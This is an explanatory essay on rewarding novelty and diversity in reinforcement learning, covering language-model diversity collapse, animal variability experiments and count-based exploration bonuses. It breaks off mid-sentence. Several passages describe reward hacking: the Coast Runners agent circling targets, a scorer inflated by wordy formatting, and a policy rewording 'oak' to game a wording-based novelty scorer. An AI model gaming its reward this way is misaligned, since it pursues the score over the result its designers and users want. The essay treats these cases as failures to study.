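# Rewarding novelty and diversity in reinforcement learning: what such rewards teach, how they fail, and how to specify them

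## What it means to reward a kind of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that acts followed by high rewards become more likely. The reward usually stands for a particular result, such as a won game or a correct sum. But some rewards are given for any act that is new, hard to predict, or unlike the others in a group. Here, "variety reward" means any reward of this kind. Engineers use variety rewards to make a learner search unfamiliar ground and, more recently, to keep language models from giving everyone the same answer. These rewards are harder to specify than they seem, because words like "novel" and "diverse" leave most of the reward undefined.

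### How a reward changes behaviour

A learner's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do, in practice nearly always a neural network. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard notation: s for the state the learner observes, a for its action, r for the reward and π for the policy, so that π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, offer a household example. A cleaning robot earns positive rewards for moves that bring a mug closer to the sink, and a negative reward if it breaks the mug. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for a little less:

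G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Because the robot is trained to maximise its return, it can learn to do something that earns no reward now, such as putting down a plate to free its gripper, if that leads to more reward later.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, compare the reward for each action with the reward the learner normally gets. They then shift the network's weights to make the action more probable if it did better than normal and less probable if it did worse. This happens many thousands of times. The designer's reasons for choosing the rewards affect the network only through the reward numbers.

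Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict text, which produces a "base" model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual next steps as instruction tuning, training a reward model, and then reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The reward model is a second network that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how the language model then adapts to the reward model's scores while a constraint keeps it close to its fine-tuned starting point. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model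 directly on the compared pairs.

In all of this the prompt x plays the part of the state and the whole answer y the part of the action. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, write the standard goal as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the price of drifting. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and judges each against the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two barely move. Each answer earns its score alone. But the group is there, and nothing stops a designer from also paying for how its members differ.

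### One act, or a changing class of acts

If a designer rewards a learner for pressing the left lever, anyone can check for that behaviour by watching a single press, and the thousandth press gets the same reward as the first. Training strengthens left-pressing until the learner does little else, which is what the designer asked for.

"Do something you have not done before" describes a class of behaviour whose members change as the learner acts. If the learner spins around and is rewarded, spinning is no longer in the class. Yet the update described above makes spinning more likely, even though it is now the one act certain to earn nothing next time. If the learner still keeps earning rewards, training must have strengthened something more general than any single act, perhaps a way of avoiding what it has already done, or just a large amount of randomness in its choices. People who train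 animals by rewarding only new tricks are counting on the animal learning to avoid what it has already done.

The lever reward has the form r(s, a). A novelty reward has the form r(s, a, H), where H is some record of the past, so two outwardly identical spins can receive different rewards. *Reward Function Design*, a post on AI alignment, therefore counts curiosity and novelty rewards among the rare textbook rewards that depend on more than visible actions and the state of the world. A policy whose only input is the current scene cannot adjust to which acts are still rewarded, except through slow changes to its weights, so the learner needs some access to H to be novel on purpose.

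### Four notions that come apart

People use "novel", "surprising", "varied" and "interesting" almost interchangeably, and for ordinary purposes this does no harm. A reward has to pick one.

A behaviour is novel when it differs from a record of earlier behaviours. Unpredictability is relative to a forecast, and surprise is the size of the forecast's error. Diversity is a property of a set and doesn't depend on the order of its members. Ten paintings can be diverse even if none of them is new. Interestingness depends on what a particular observer knows and cares about.

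Suppose a dog performs ten different tricks in a fixed order, over and over. Any ten tricks in a row are all different, so the performance stays as diverse as ten tricks can be. But only the first round is novel, and anyone who has seen it can predict the rest. Interest depends on who is watching, since a child who has just walked in may be delighted while the owner is bored. Now suppose a second dog has only two tricks, and a coin flip decides which one it performs each time. Its performance is far less diverse and stops being novel almost at once, but nobody can expect to predict more than half of its tricks correctly.

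Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, reviewed decades of mathematical proposals and found that researchers often confused novelty with surprise. They distinguish the two by mechanism. Detecting novelty requires consulting memory, whereas surprise requires a prediction that fails, so a familiar thing can still surprise by appearing at an unexpected moment. The distinction seems to matter in people as well. *Novelty is not surprise*, an experiment on human decision-making, fitted a learning model to participants' choices and found that surprise changed how fast they learned, while novelty drove them to explore.

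Something can be novel and unpredictable without being interesting. Barto and colleagues take an example from earlier work, the "snow" on an untuned television. Every frame is one of a vast number of equally likely patterns, so nobody can predict it in detail and almost certainly nobody has seen it before, but it is very boring.

### Why designers pay for variety

The older reason for rewarding novelty is that task rewards are often sparse. Imagine a maze with four possible moves at each step and a single reward after twenty correct moves. A learner moving at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), and until then every attempt scores zero, so it has no signal to learn from. Bista lists such sparse-reward traps among the common failures of the field. An exploration bonus, a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, gives the learner feedback before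 it first reaches the exit. The designer rewards visits to unfamiliar corridors only because they help the learner find the exit.

The newer reason is that language models give very uniform answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each, and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree request. When asked to pick any English word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For comparison, Parikh used older surveys in which American undergraduates listed members of a category, and 31% of them named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 shared categories. The students wrote long lists while the models gave one word, so the comparison is not matched, but a threefold gap on trees is hard to explain by that difference in procedure.

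That shows uniformity, but showing that training causes it requires comparing the same model before and after. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 200 questions with ten sampled answers each. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 distinct clusters on average and the tuned model's into 3.58, and the share of questions with just one cluster rose from 1% to 28.5%. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training, on 15 tasks with 16 answers per prompt. The estimated effective number of distinct meanings in a set of answers was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. An earlier result by Yang and Holtzman, reported in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), shows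 a similar drop on a finer scale, with the number of plausible next steps at each point in a text falling from around 12 to around 1.2.

Some of the evidence for this narrowing has been challenged. Jiang and colleagues (2025) described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models converging on the same ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), argues that the baseline was too easy, because it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs passed the original threshold for convergence. Some effect survived, since the original paper's pairs passed two to three times as often. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared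 time to a river. The objection doesn't apply to Parikh's exact matching, which uses no similarity threshold. Narrowing is common but not universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the target on some datasets.

Some of the lost variety was also worth losing, because it consisted of different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained, but on one set of programming problems less than 10% did. With stories, variety conflicts with judged quality. The finished models produced about 2.6 distinct meanings per prompt, down from the base model's 6.9, yet a judging model chose their stories more than 97% of the time.

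SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, is the main cause of the lost diversity, at least in the open models that researchers can inspect stage by stage. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one version of Olmo 3 and 38% in another, while the final reinforcement learning stage changed it by only about five points in either direction. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT first, the resulting models kept 93% of the diversity but were much less accurate. Parikh's measurements on a larger Olmo model also show the largest drop at SFT, though part of that drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

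Still, the ordinary reward does nothing to bring variety back, and it can make matters worse. The goal written above has a known solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model recommends Lisbon and Kyoto equally often, and the reward model scores Lisbon 0.1 higher. With β at 0.02, the exponential favours Lisbon by e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the small difference in score leads to Lisbon being chosen over Kyoto more than 99% of the time. If the two scores are equal, the starting proportions stay the same, so an answer that fine-tuning made rare stays rare. In a small experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on reward alone came to recommend the same city repeatedly.

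This is why there is interest in rewarding variety directly. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that favour rare or diverse answers, including one that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a quality gate, so an answer is rewarded for differing from the others only if it first meets a quality condition. The case for such rewards looks strongest for stories and contested questions, and weakest for code, where most of the missing variety consisted of errors.

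### What the bare word leaves open

A variety reward needs a description (the features in which two behaviours are compared), a record or set to compare behaviours against, and a score that turns the differences into a number. In the method of Chen and colleagues, for example, the description is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to each answer so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The set is the group of answers sampled for one prompt. The score is a determinant, which grows as the embeddings spread out in more directions.

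Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict. The clearest evidence concerns the description. Karouzos and colleagues found that over the course of training, the stories written by one version of Olmo 3 became much more diverse in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences) but much less diverse in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20 on a measure of distance between embeddings). Under a reward for varied wording, this training would have counted as a large improvement.

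The record of past behaviour used to judge novelty matters just as much. If the dog's owner remembers only the last nine tricks, every trick in the fixed cycle of ten will always count as new. The choice of comparison also mattered when Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit". Durian is original compared with the usual answers to "Name a fruit", but it was the most common reply to the new question, at 44%.

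The score is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it seems like bookkeeping. When Chen and colleagues ran their city experiment with the average distance between pairs of answers instead of the determinant, two cities came to dominate the recommendations. The determinant produced the widest spread of cities. Average distance can be high even when the answers form only two tight clusters, as long as the clusters are far apart.

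### When the reward and the intention differ

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward pays for and what its designer wanted. Reward hacking is earning a high reward through such a mismatch. The first is a fact about the reward, and it can sit there harmlessly until a learner finds it. The second is something that a learner does, and it requires no malice or even understanding, just the ordinary process of making well-paid acts more likely. (Usage varies. *Reward Function Design* treats "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "outer misalignment" as near-synonyms.)

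The standard documented case, which does not involve variety, comes from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a spot where the targets reappeared and circled there collecting points instead of finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues give a hypothetical household example, in which a robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

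In the boat example, the designers could at least say afterwards that they had meant it to finish the race. "Be original" is a less specific goal, and a measure of originality can go wrong before any learner has tried to exploit it. In a pilot for the census, Parikh scored free-form answers by how far apart their embeddings lay, and a model called ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier in content. On inspection, the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, the same model was in the more conventional half, and every answer it gave had also been given by at least one other model. Nobody was training on that score, but if it had been the reward, a model could have increased its reward by writing longer, oddly formatted answers while still saying "oak".

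## Can reward strengthen novelty itself?

The best-known evidence that an animal can learn to produce novel behaviour in general, rather than just one new behaviour after another, comes from two rough-toothed dolphins in Hawaii in the 1960s. Researchers still disagree about what the dolphins learned. The same question arises for machines, because a learner that has acquired a general rule can keep producing new behaviour after one that has only acquired a long list of behaviours would run out.

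### Malia and Hou

In *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, Pryor and Chase (2014) retell the study, which Karen Pryor first reported with colleagues in 1969. Trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium, wanted to show the public how they start to train a behaviour. They blew a whistle while the dolphin, Malia, was making a movement they liked, and then gave her a fish, so that she could tell exactly which movement had earned it. They needed an untrained behaviour to work on at each of the four daily shows, so they chose a different one every time. To their surprise, Malia then offered a movement that nobody had taught her. She swam fast, rolled onto her back, lifted her tail into the air and coasted across the tank. Over the next few weeks she leapt upside down, swam in corkscrews, and turned over underwater to draw long curves in the silt with her fin.

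Nobody had planned this, so the trainers repeated the procedure with Hou, a young female with no experience of experiments, and this time they recorded everything. The plan was to reward a new type of movement in each session. A movement qualified if it fell outside the animal's normal swimming. Three people watched, one of them through the glass wall of the tank, and a single tape captured their comments and the trainer's whistle. (Pryor and Chase give the number of sessions as 32 in one place and 33 in another.)

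The plan mostly failed for two weeks. In one early session, the trainers stopped rewarding Hou for porpoising (leaping smoothly out of the water and back in). She leapt in front of the trainer and swam in a large circle 25 times in twelve and a half minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool, which the trainer rewarded. Hou tended to swim in circles when she earned nothing for a while, so the trainers sometimes broke their own rule and rewarded an old behaviour to keep her going.

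On the 16th day, Hou became extremely active as soon as the trainer appeared. She performed a new mid-air flip 44 times. Between flips, she produced some of her old behaviours and three more new ones: an upside-down tail slap, a sideways tail swipe and a spin in the air.

Training ended because Hou's movements had become so complex that the trainers struggled to tell them apart or describe them, which made it hard to judge which ones were new and should be rewarded. Both dolphins went on doing unexpected things afterwards, including when nobody had asked. Hou learned to leap over the partitions between tanks to reach other dolphins, which captive dolphins very seldom do. Malia once jumped out of the water, skidded across six feet of wet pavement and tapped a trainer on the ankle with her snout. These anecdotes are weak evidence that the training caused the behavior, because there were no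 untrained dolphins to compare them with, and Malia may simply have been unusual.

### A trick or a class of tricks

The most famous interpretation of the study comes from Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). Bateson, a philosopher at the institute next to the park, had brought Malia to the attention of the US Navy, which then funded the work with Hou. He distinguished levels of learning. In Learning I, an animal gets better at choosing from a fixed set of options, like a rat discovering which lever gives food. In Learning II, the set of options itself changes.

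Repeating the rewarded movement was the right thing to do until the next show. The dolphin therefore had to learn something about the series of shows, which no single show could teach her. Guddemi (2023) summarises Bateson's conclusion that Malia learned she had to do something "new" in her relationship with the trainer, and that newness is a more abstract category than any movement.

Bateson also argued more generally that rewarding a class of acts differs from rewarding a single act. A rat that gets hurt investigating a strange object learns to avoid that object. But the purpose of exploring is to find out which objects to avoid, so the exploration succeeded, and the rat has no reason to explore less. If exploration were an ordinary act, the pain should have made it rarer, and Bateson says the evidence from rats shows that it doesn't. If he is right, we can't assume that rewarding novelty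 will increase it the way rewarding lever-pressing increases lever-pressing.

Bateson's account of the facts is less reliable than his logic. He puts Hou's burst of new behaviour in the 15th session and says that four of the behaviours had never been observed in her species. Pryor and Chase put it on the 16th day and say that Hou stayed within the normal range of her species, while Malia did things the trainers had never seen in any dolphin. Pryor worked on the study, so her version is probably more reliable, and the most impressive detail in Bateson's account may actually be about Malia. Bateson also reports that in each of the first fourteen sessions Hou kept uselessly repeating whatever had earned her fish in the session before. Being wrong upset her so much that the trainers gave her many fish she had not earned.

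Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, re-examined the 1969 report and found it questionable evidence for the usual claim that trainers can strengthen novelty directly by rewarding it. A simpler explanation relies on two familiar facts about learning. Animals repeat what earns a reward, and when an act stops earning its reward (extinction), their behaviour becomes more variable for a while before they give up.

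Holth's *Variability as an Operant?* describes a demonstration by Iversen in which rats photographed themselves whenever they moved a pole. While every movement of the pole earned a reward, the rats used almost exactly the same posture each time. When the rewards stopped, their postures quickly became very varied. Hou's training met all the conditions for this explanation, because it stopped rewarding each old trick and then rewarded whatever new behaviour appeared.

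The burst of four new behaviours on day 16 looks more like a discovery than like growing frustration, and Pryor and Chase compare it to the sudden rise in accuracy when an animal solves a difficult discrimination task. But extinction could also explain it. Holth points out that extinction gets faster with repetition, so by day 16 Hou may have been abandoning unrewarded acts quickly enough to try several new ones in a session. The study has a full record of only one animal, and that record fits both explanations.

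### Later dolphins and killer whales

Most later studies use an easier rule. Kuczaj and Eskelinen (2014), in *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited*, taught three male bottlenose dolphins a "vary" signal. To earn a reward, a dolphin had to do something it had not yet done in that session, even if it had done it in earlier ones. The study counted the signal as learned after four sessions in a row with at least three different behaviours and no repeats, which took two of the dolphins 69 sessions and the third 74.

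Once the dolphins had learned the rule, they repeated themselves at the first opportunity in only nine of 161 test runs. Each dolphin averaged between five and ten different behaviours per run, and one of them, Leo, once produced 24. They often kept the beginning of a behaviour and changed the end, for instance by whistling and waving a fin, then whistling and sinking, then whistling and rolling over. Another common method was to add something to the previous behaviour, for instance by making a sound, then making a sound while swimming in a circle, then doing both while spitting.

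The dolphins produced some behaviours that nobody had rewarded, but Kuczaj and Eskelinen call the task more a test of memory than of creativity. If a dolphin began to open each session with the same routine, the trainers withheld the reward so that it would not learn a set sequence. Lawrence, Borger-Turner and colleagues, who worked with three experienced male dolphins, likewise treat the "create" signal as a rule against repetition.

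In *Killer whale innovation*, Hill, Weiss and colleagues (2022) trained nine killer whales in Texas and France on a similar rule for about a year. In tests, the whales responded correctly 89% of the time on average. Nearly all of the correct responses were behaviours the trainers had already taught them, though four whales each produced one or two that they had not been taught.

Hill and colleagues compared the whales' scores with a chance level of 50%, which is too low for an animal that knows many tricks. In sessions of 9, 18 and 25 trials, the lengths they compared, a whale that knew 80 tricks and picked one at random each time would do a trick it hadn't yet done in that session about 89% of the time. Real whales have favourite tricks, so without memory they would repeat themselves more often than this, and memory probably did play a part. But the percentage alone is not enough to show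 that the whales were avoiding what they had already done.

### Rewarding variation in the laboratory

With pigeons and rats, a computer can record exactly what the animal has done. The usual unit is a short sequence of pecks on a left key and a right key. Four pecks give 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences, such as LLRL, and eight pecks give 256.

Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, describe several ways of rewarding variation. Under a lag schedule, a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the last n sequences (five for Lag 5). Under a frequency-dependent schedule, either only the rarest response earns food or, in a milder form, rare responses earn food more often than common ones. A threshold schedule rewards any sequence that makes up no more than a certain share of the total, which was 9% in one experiment with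 four-peck sequences.

These sound like rewards for being unpredictable, but a learner with a good memory can satisfy them while being completely predictable. Take four-peck sequences under Lag 5. A pigeon that runs through the same six sequences in the same order never repeats any of its last five, so it always earns food. Now take a pigeon that chooses each peck by the toss of a coin. Its new sequence differs from any given earlier one with probability 15/16, so it earns food with probability

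(15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.72

The predictable pigeon therefore earns over a third more food than the random one. With eight-peck sequences the difference almost disappears, because the random pigeon succeeds with probability (255/256)⁵, or about 98%. A good memory can add very little to that, and a cycle of eight-peck sequences is much harder to remember.

Animals' behavior broadly fits this arithmetic. Holth reports that pigeons in Machado's experiments cycled through simple sequences when the lag was low, and became more random when the sequences were complex. When Machado used a mild frequency-dependent schedule with single pecks, his pigeons came to alternate strictly between left and right, which balances the two keys perfectly but is completely predictable. Nergaard and Holth describe another experiment in which pigeons found orderly strategies under Lag 1 and Lag 5 but not under Lag 10, where they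 also earned much less.

Holth's own laboratory avoided the need for sequences by giving rats four different responses: pressing a left lever, a right lever or a wooden lever, or poking their nose into an opening with a light sensor. The schedule was Lag 3, so a response produced water only if the rat had done the other three since last doing it. By session 56, the rats were cycling through all four, and almost every response produced water.

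In the next session the experimenters hung a chain from the ceiling. The rat whose record Holth shows pulled the chain almost immediately and got water. It then pulled the chain several more times, although this earned nothing. If the water had strengthened novelty, the rat should have tried something else. Sixteen sessions later, the rat was mixing chain pulls with its other responses in an irregular order, and it was earning water less reliably than it had when it cycled through four responses.

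Pryor and Chase describe a 1997 experiment by Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland in which a computer analysed budgerigars' calls and gave food for a call that was different enough from up to the last three. Most of the birds modified or recombined their existing calls. One bird met the requirement by pecking the wall of the chamber, presumably because the computer registered the noise as a very unusual call. Pryor and Chase see this as evidence of real novelty, which is reasonable because no other bird did it. It is also reward hacking, because the experimenters wanted varied calls and the bird earned food without making a call.

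### Is variability something that reward can strengthen?

In *Variability is an operant*, Page and Neuringer (1985) argued that variability is a property of behaviour that reward can increase directly, just as it can increase how hard or fast an animal pecks. An operant is a class of behaviour that becomes more frequent because of its consequences. Neuringer later proposed that animals have some internal random process that reward can switch on.

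The argument starts from the observation that animals vary more when their reward depends on it. Nobody now disputes this, but it was once in doubt because Schwartz had found that pigeons stayed repetitive even when he required them to vary. His pigeons had to peck each of two keys exactly four times to move a light across a grid, and a fifth peck on either key ended the trial. Page and Neuringer blamed this restriction. Only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck sequences have four pecks on each key, so even a bird pecking at random would fail 73% of the time. Without the restriction, their pigeons earned more food. In another experiment, raising the lag from 5 to 25 increased the share of different sequences the pigeons produced, though it fell slightly by Lag 50.

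Page and Neuringer also had to rule out other causes of the extra variation. Food that comes irregularly or late can make behaviour more variable by itself, so they used a "yoked" control. A yoked bird receives food on the same pattern of trials as an earlier bird (or as itself in an earlier session), whatever sequences it pecks, so varying earns it no extra food. Yoked birds were relatively repetitive, so irregular or late food can't be the main cause.

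Nergaard and Holth accept that, but they object that the yoked control doesn't rule out extinction as the cause of the variation. Under a lag schedule, a bird that keeps pecking the same sequence stops earning food. A yoked bird can peck the same sequence for the whole session and still get food now and then. Its repetition isn't regularly extinguished, and regular extinction may make the other bird vary.

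In the alternative account, which Machado and Barba developed and Nergaard and Holth favour, the bird varies its behaviour without having to learn to be variable. When a sequence earns food, the bird repeats all or part of it. The repetition earns nothing, so that behaviour weakens and the bird becomes more variable. Eventually it does something it hasn't done for a while, this earns food, and the process starts again. No single response can take over, because recently rewarded responses keep losing strength and neglected ones keep gaining it.

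This objection to the yoked control is sound, but no control could meet it, because any rule that rewards variation has to withhold reward from repetition. The extinction account also has trouble explaining why behavior stays varied on easy schedules. A bird choosing at random among 256 sequences under Lag 5 goes without food only about once in fifty trials, which leaves little extinction to keep it varying. In one of Page and Neuringer's sessions, every sequence earned food. Nergaard and Holth reply that extinction could have produced the variation earlier in training. They also argue that the bird's real units of behavior are probably single pecks or pairs of pecks, not the whole sequences that experimenters count. An experiment by Machado supports them on this point. He rewarded pigeons according to how often they switched keys, which is simple to repeat, and their eight-peck sequences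 became more varied.

Another test of Page and Neuringer's view is whether variability responds to reward as other properties of behavior do. Reward normally works best on whatever came just before it, so delaying it weakens its effect. Odum and colleagues found that delays weakened repetition but mostly left variation unaffected. Morris rewarded pigeons only for four-peck sequences that differed from the previous two. Fewer than 32% of sequences met this rule when the pigeons could peck freely, but about 75% did when they had to pause for two seconds after each peck. Random choice would give 88%. Alcohol disrupts learned repetition but has little effect on learned variation.

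Nergaard and Holth conclude that variability is not an ordinary rewardable property. Neuringer interprets the same results as evidence for his internal random process, because a bird that varies at random doesn't need to remember anything, so interfering with its memory should do no harm. Their point of agreement is more useful for thinking about machines. Both think that an animal on a demanding schedule has largely stopped using its memory of what it did before. It isn't following the rule "do something you have not done recently", even though the experimenters would describe the schedule that way.

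Nergaard and Holth also mention that animals on variation schedules do better with longer sequences, even though long sequences are usually harder to learn than short ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because longer pecking sequences offer more possibilities and so make random choice more successful. Under Lag 5, random choice succeeds 72% of the time with four pecks, 92% with six and 98% with eight. Page and Neuringer found no significant change in how varied the pecks were within a sequence as sequences got longer.

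The moment-to-moment records are harder for Page and Neuringer to explain. Neuringer himself found that an animal was likely to start its next sequence on the key that had just earned it food, and to switch keys after a failure. When pigeons and rats had to complete four qualifying sequences to earn food, they varied more in the first two than in the last two. Normally, rewarded features of behavior become stronger as the reward approaches, but here the animals varied less and repeated themselves more.

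On balance, the extinction account explains more of the details without needing a new mechanism. It doesn't rule out the other view, because both predict that animals will vary their behavior when variation earns food. The two would differ more clearly on whether an animal that has learned to vary one behavior will also vary others. Holth quotes Neuringer and Jensen's own summary that varying is "generally limited to the reinforced set". As far as these experiments show, a pigeon that has learned to vary its pecks on two keys has not learned to vary its behavior in general.

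### What an artificial learner could acquire

Policy-gradient training strengthens or weakens particular acts and has no separate mechanism for strengthening novelty, much as the extinction account says of animal learning. One such update would produce repetition like the rat's chain-pulling. A network can learn a general rule only because all its behaviour depends on the same weights, so changing its response to one situation affects what it does in others.

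To follow the general rule, a model also needs to see the record of what it has done, and a language model can't see it when it answers each request in a fresh conversation. In GRPO, too, the model writes each answer in a group without seeing the others. Such a model can do no better than spread its choices evenly. In the example with 16 sequences and Lag 5, that would earn a reward 72% of the time, and further training could not raise that rate. An even spread may be all the designer wants, for instance if the model currently always says "oak", but the model will have learned a set of probabilities rather than the general rule of doing what it hasn't done.

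The weights can act as a crude memory during training. Suppose the reward compares each answer with everything the model has produced so far in training. When an answer becomes common, it is no longer rewarded, the updates make it less likely, and another answer takes its place. The training process keeps moving the model on in this way, so the model seems to be constantly inventing. When training ends and the weights stop changing, the model will keep drawing on whatever it favoured last. Unlike Hou, who could still learn after her sessions ended, a deployed model with fixed weights and no record of its past answers can't learn.

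A policy that receives its earlier outputs as part of its input can learn the general rule, but it doesn't have to. If every training episode starts with an empty record and requires ten trees, the policy can memorise ten trees in a fixed order and choose each one by looking only at its last answer. The dolphin trainers blocked the same shortcut when they stopped rewarding set routines.

A memorised list of answers has to fail during training for "do what has not been done" to be easier to learn. The designer could start episodes with different records, include some answers in those records that the policy did not produce, and make some episodes longer than any list the policy could hold. Only a policy that reads the record would then keep earning the reward. This is a prediction based on how the training works, not an experimental result.

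### How to tell the difference

Under a lag schedule, a fixed cycle and a policy that truly avoids its record can earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't show which one was learned. A better test is to stop all learning, add items the policy did not produce to its record, and see whether its behaviour changes. The table uses the earlier example to compare three things a learner might have acquired.

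| What the learner does | What it needs to remember | Success under Lag 5 with 16 sequences | Success with 256 sequences | What happens when the tester adds an item to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed cycle of six | Its place in the cycle | 100% | 100% | It still produces the item when its turn comes |
| Chooses at random | Nothing | 72% | 98% | It produces the item as often as before |
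| Avoids what is on the record | The last five sequences | 100% | 100% | It avoids the item |

Suppose a language model names twenty trees about equally often, and the tester adds ten of them to the record of its previous answers. About half of its next answers will be repeats if it chooses at random, but almost none will be if it has learned to avoid what is on the record. The tester can then put all twenty on the record. A model that has only learned a list will have no new answers left, while one that has learned the general rule of avoiding the record should name a twenty-first tree if it knows one.

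The test needs to compare the model with itself before the variety training. Language models are trained on many lists, which rarely repeat an item, so a model may avoid visible repeats without having been rewarded for it. The prompt also should not ask for something different. Neuringer's experiments with people had a similar problem. Participants learned to produce sequences that passed statistical tests of randomness, but the experimenters had also explained the tests to them, so it is unclear how much they learned from the feedback and how much they were following instructions.

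Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this kind on a language model trained with a variety reward. Chen and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the model's answers are, but that is a different test, because a good list or a well-spread random choice would also score highly.

### Does the reward become the goal?

A policy that passes the test may still not have novelty as a goal, according to a familiar argument in AI alignment. The network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. Training preserves whatever processes inside the network led to well-rewarded acts, and these need not involve any notion of reward or novelty. A policy trained to be novel might just learn habits that happened to look novel during training, such as using rare words or setting every story on a submarine.

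The reply is that a variety reward discourages fixed habits more than most rewards do. A policy that keeps writing submarine stories stops earning reward once the record contains enough of them, whereas one that presses a lever can be rewarded every time. Training for variety therefore keeps favouring policies that can work out what will still count as new. A policy that does this in unfamiliar situations behaves as if novelty were its goal, whatever its internal workings.

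The strength of this reply depends on how long the record is. If it is long and covers everything the policy has done, most habits will eventually fail. If it is short, a simple habit like "change the subject" can work indefinitely, much as the pigeons' alternation did. So reward need not become a goal, but some variety rewards push harder in that direction than ordinary rewards do. Neither point shows what a particular network has learned.

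Even a policy that has learned to work out what counts as new may have learned what the scorer counts as new, as the budgerigar did. If the scorer compares only wording, "oak" and "a fine old oak tree" count as different answers. With both the scorer and the record in place, a policy that has learned to avoid repeating itself in the ordinary sense will name another tree, while one that has learned to satisfy the scorer can keep rewording "oak" for as long as there are new ways to say it.

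## Novelty: different from what?

To avoid scorers that reward mere rewording, designers can count how often the learner has been in the same situation, but they still have to decide which situations to treat as the same.

### Counting visits

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give the usual form of the count bonus:

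bonus(s) = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β is a constant that sets how much exploring is worth compared with the task. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A hundred visits to one room earn about 18.6 in total, while single visits to a hundred different rooms earn 100. A stricter version gives 1 for the first visit and nothing after that.

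The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in a learner's estimate of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how much the learner still has to find out about a place.

Exact counts are useless if states never recur, as with camera images. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces them with a pseudo-count. A model assigns each image a probability, ρ, then trains on that image once and assigns it a new probability, ρ′. If the model behaves like a simple tally, the number of earlier sightings must have been about

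N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one look at an image raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.19, the pseudo-count is 0.9, or about one earlier sighting. If it rises only from 0.100 to 0.101, the pseudo-count is about 90. An image the learner has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles many familiar ones.

### When the description is too fine or too coarse

If a game shows a running clock in the corner of the screen, a learner that stands still sees a new frame at every step, so N is always 1 and the bonus never falls. Standing still for a hundred steps earns 100, the same as visiting a hundred rooms.

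Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, ran into this problem in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks based on the game NetHack. They tested NovelD, an existing method that gives a bonus only the first time an observation appears in an episode (one complete attempt at the task). NovelD failed completely on full observations, which include a step counter. When they counted only the learner's position, it solved a task about getting through several rooms but failed a task called Freeze. Counting only the game's text messages reversed these results, probably because Freeze depends on using a magical object, which changes the messages but not the learner's position.

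So the designer has to know beforehand which differences will matter, which is awkward for a reward meant to lead the learner to things nobody expected. Henaff and colleagues therefore let the learner work out its own description. A network sees two consecutive observations and has to guess which action came between them. A clock is no help with this, so the network tends to ignore it. The bonus is then

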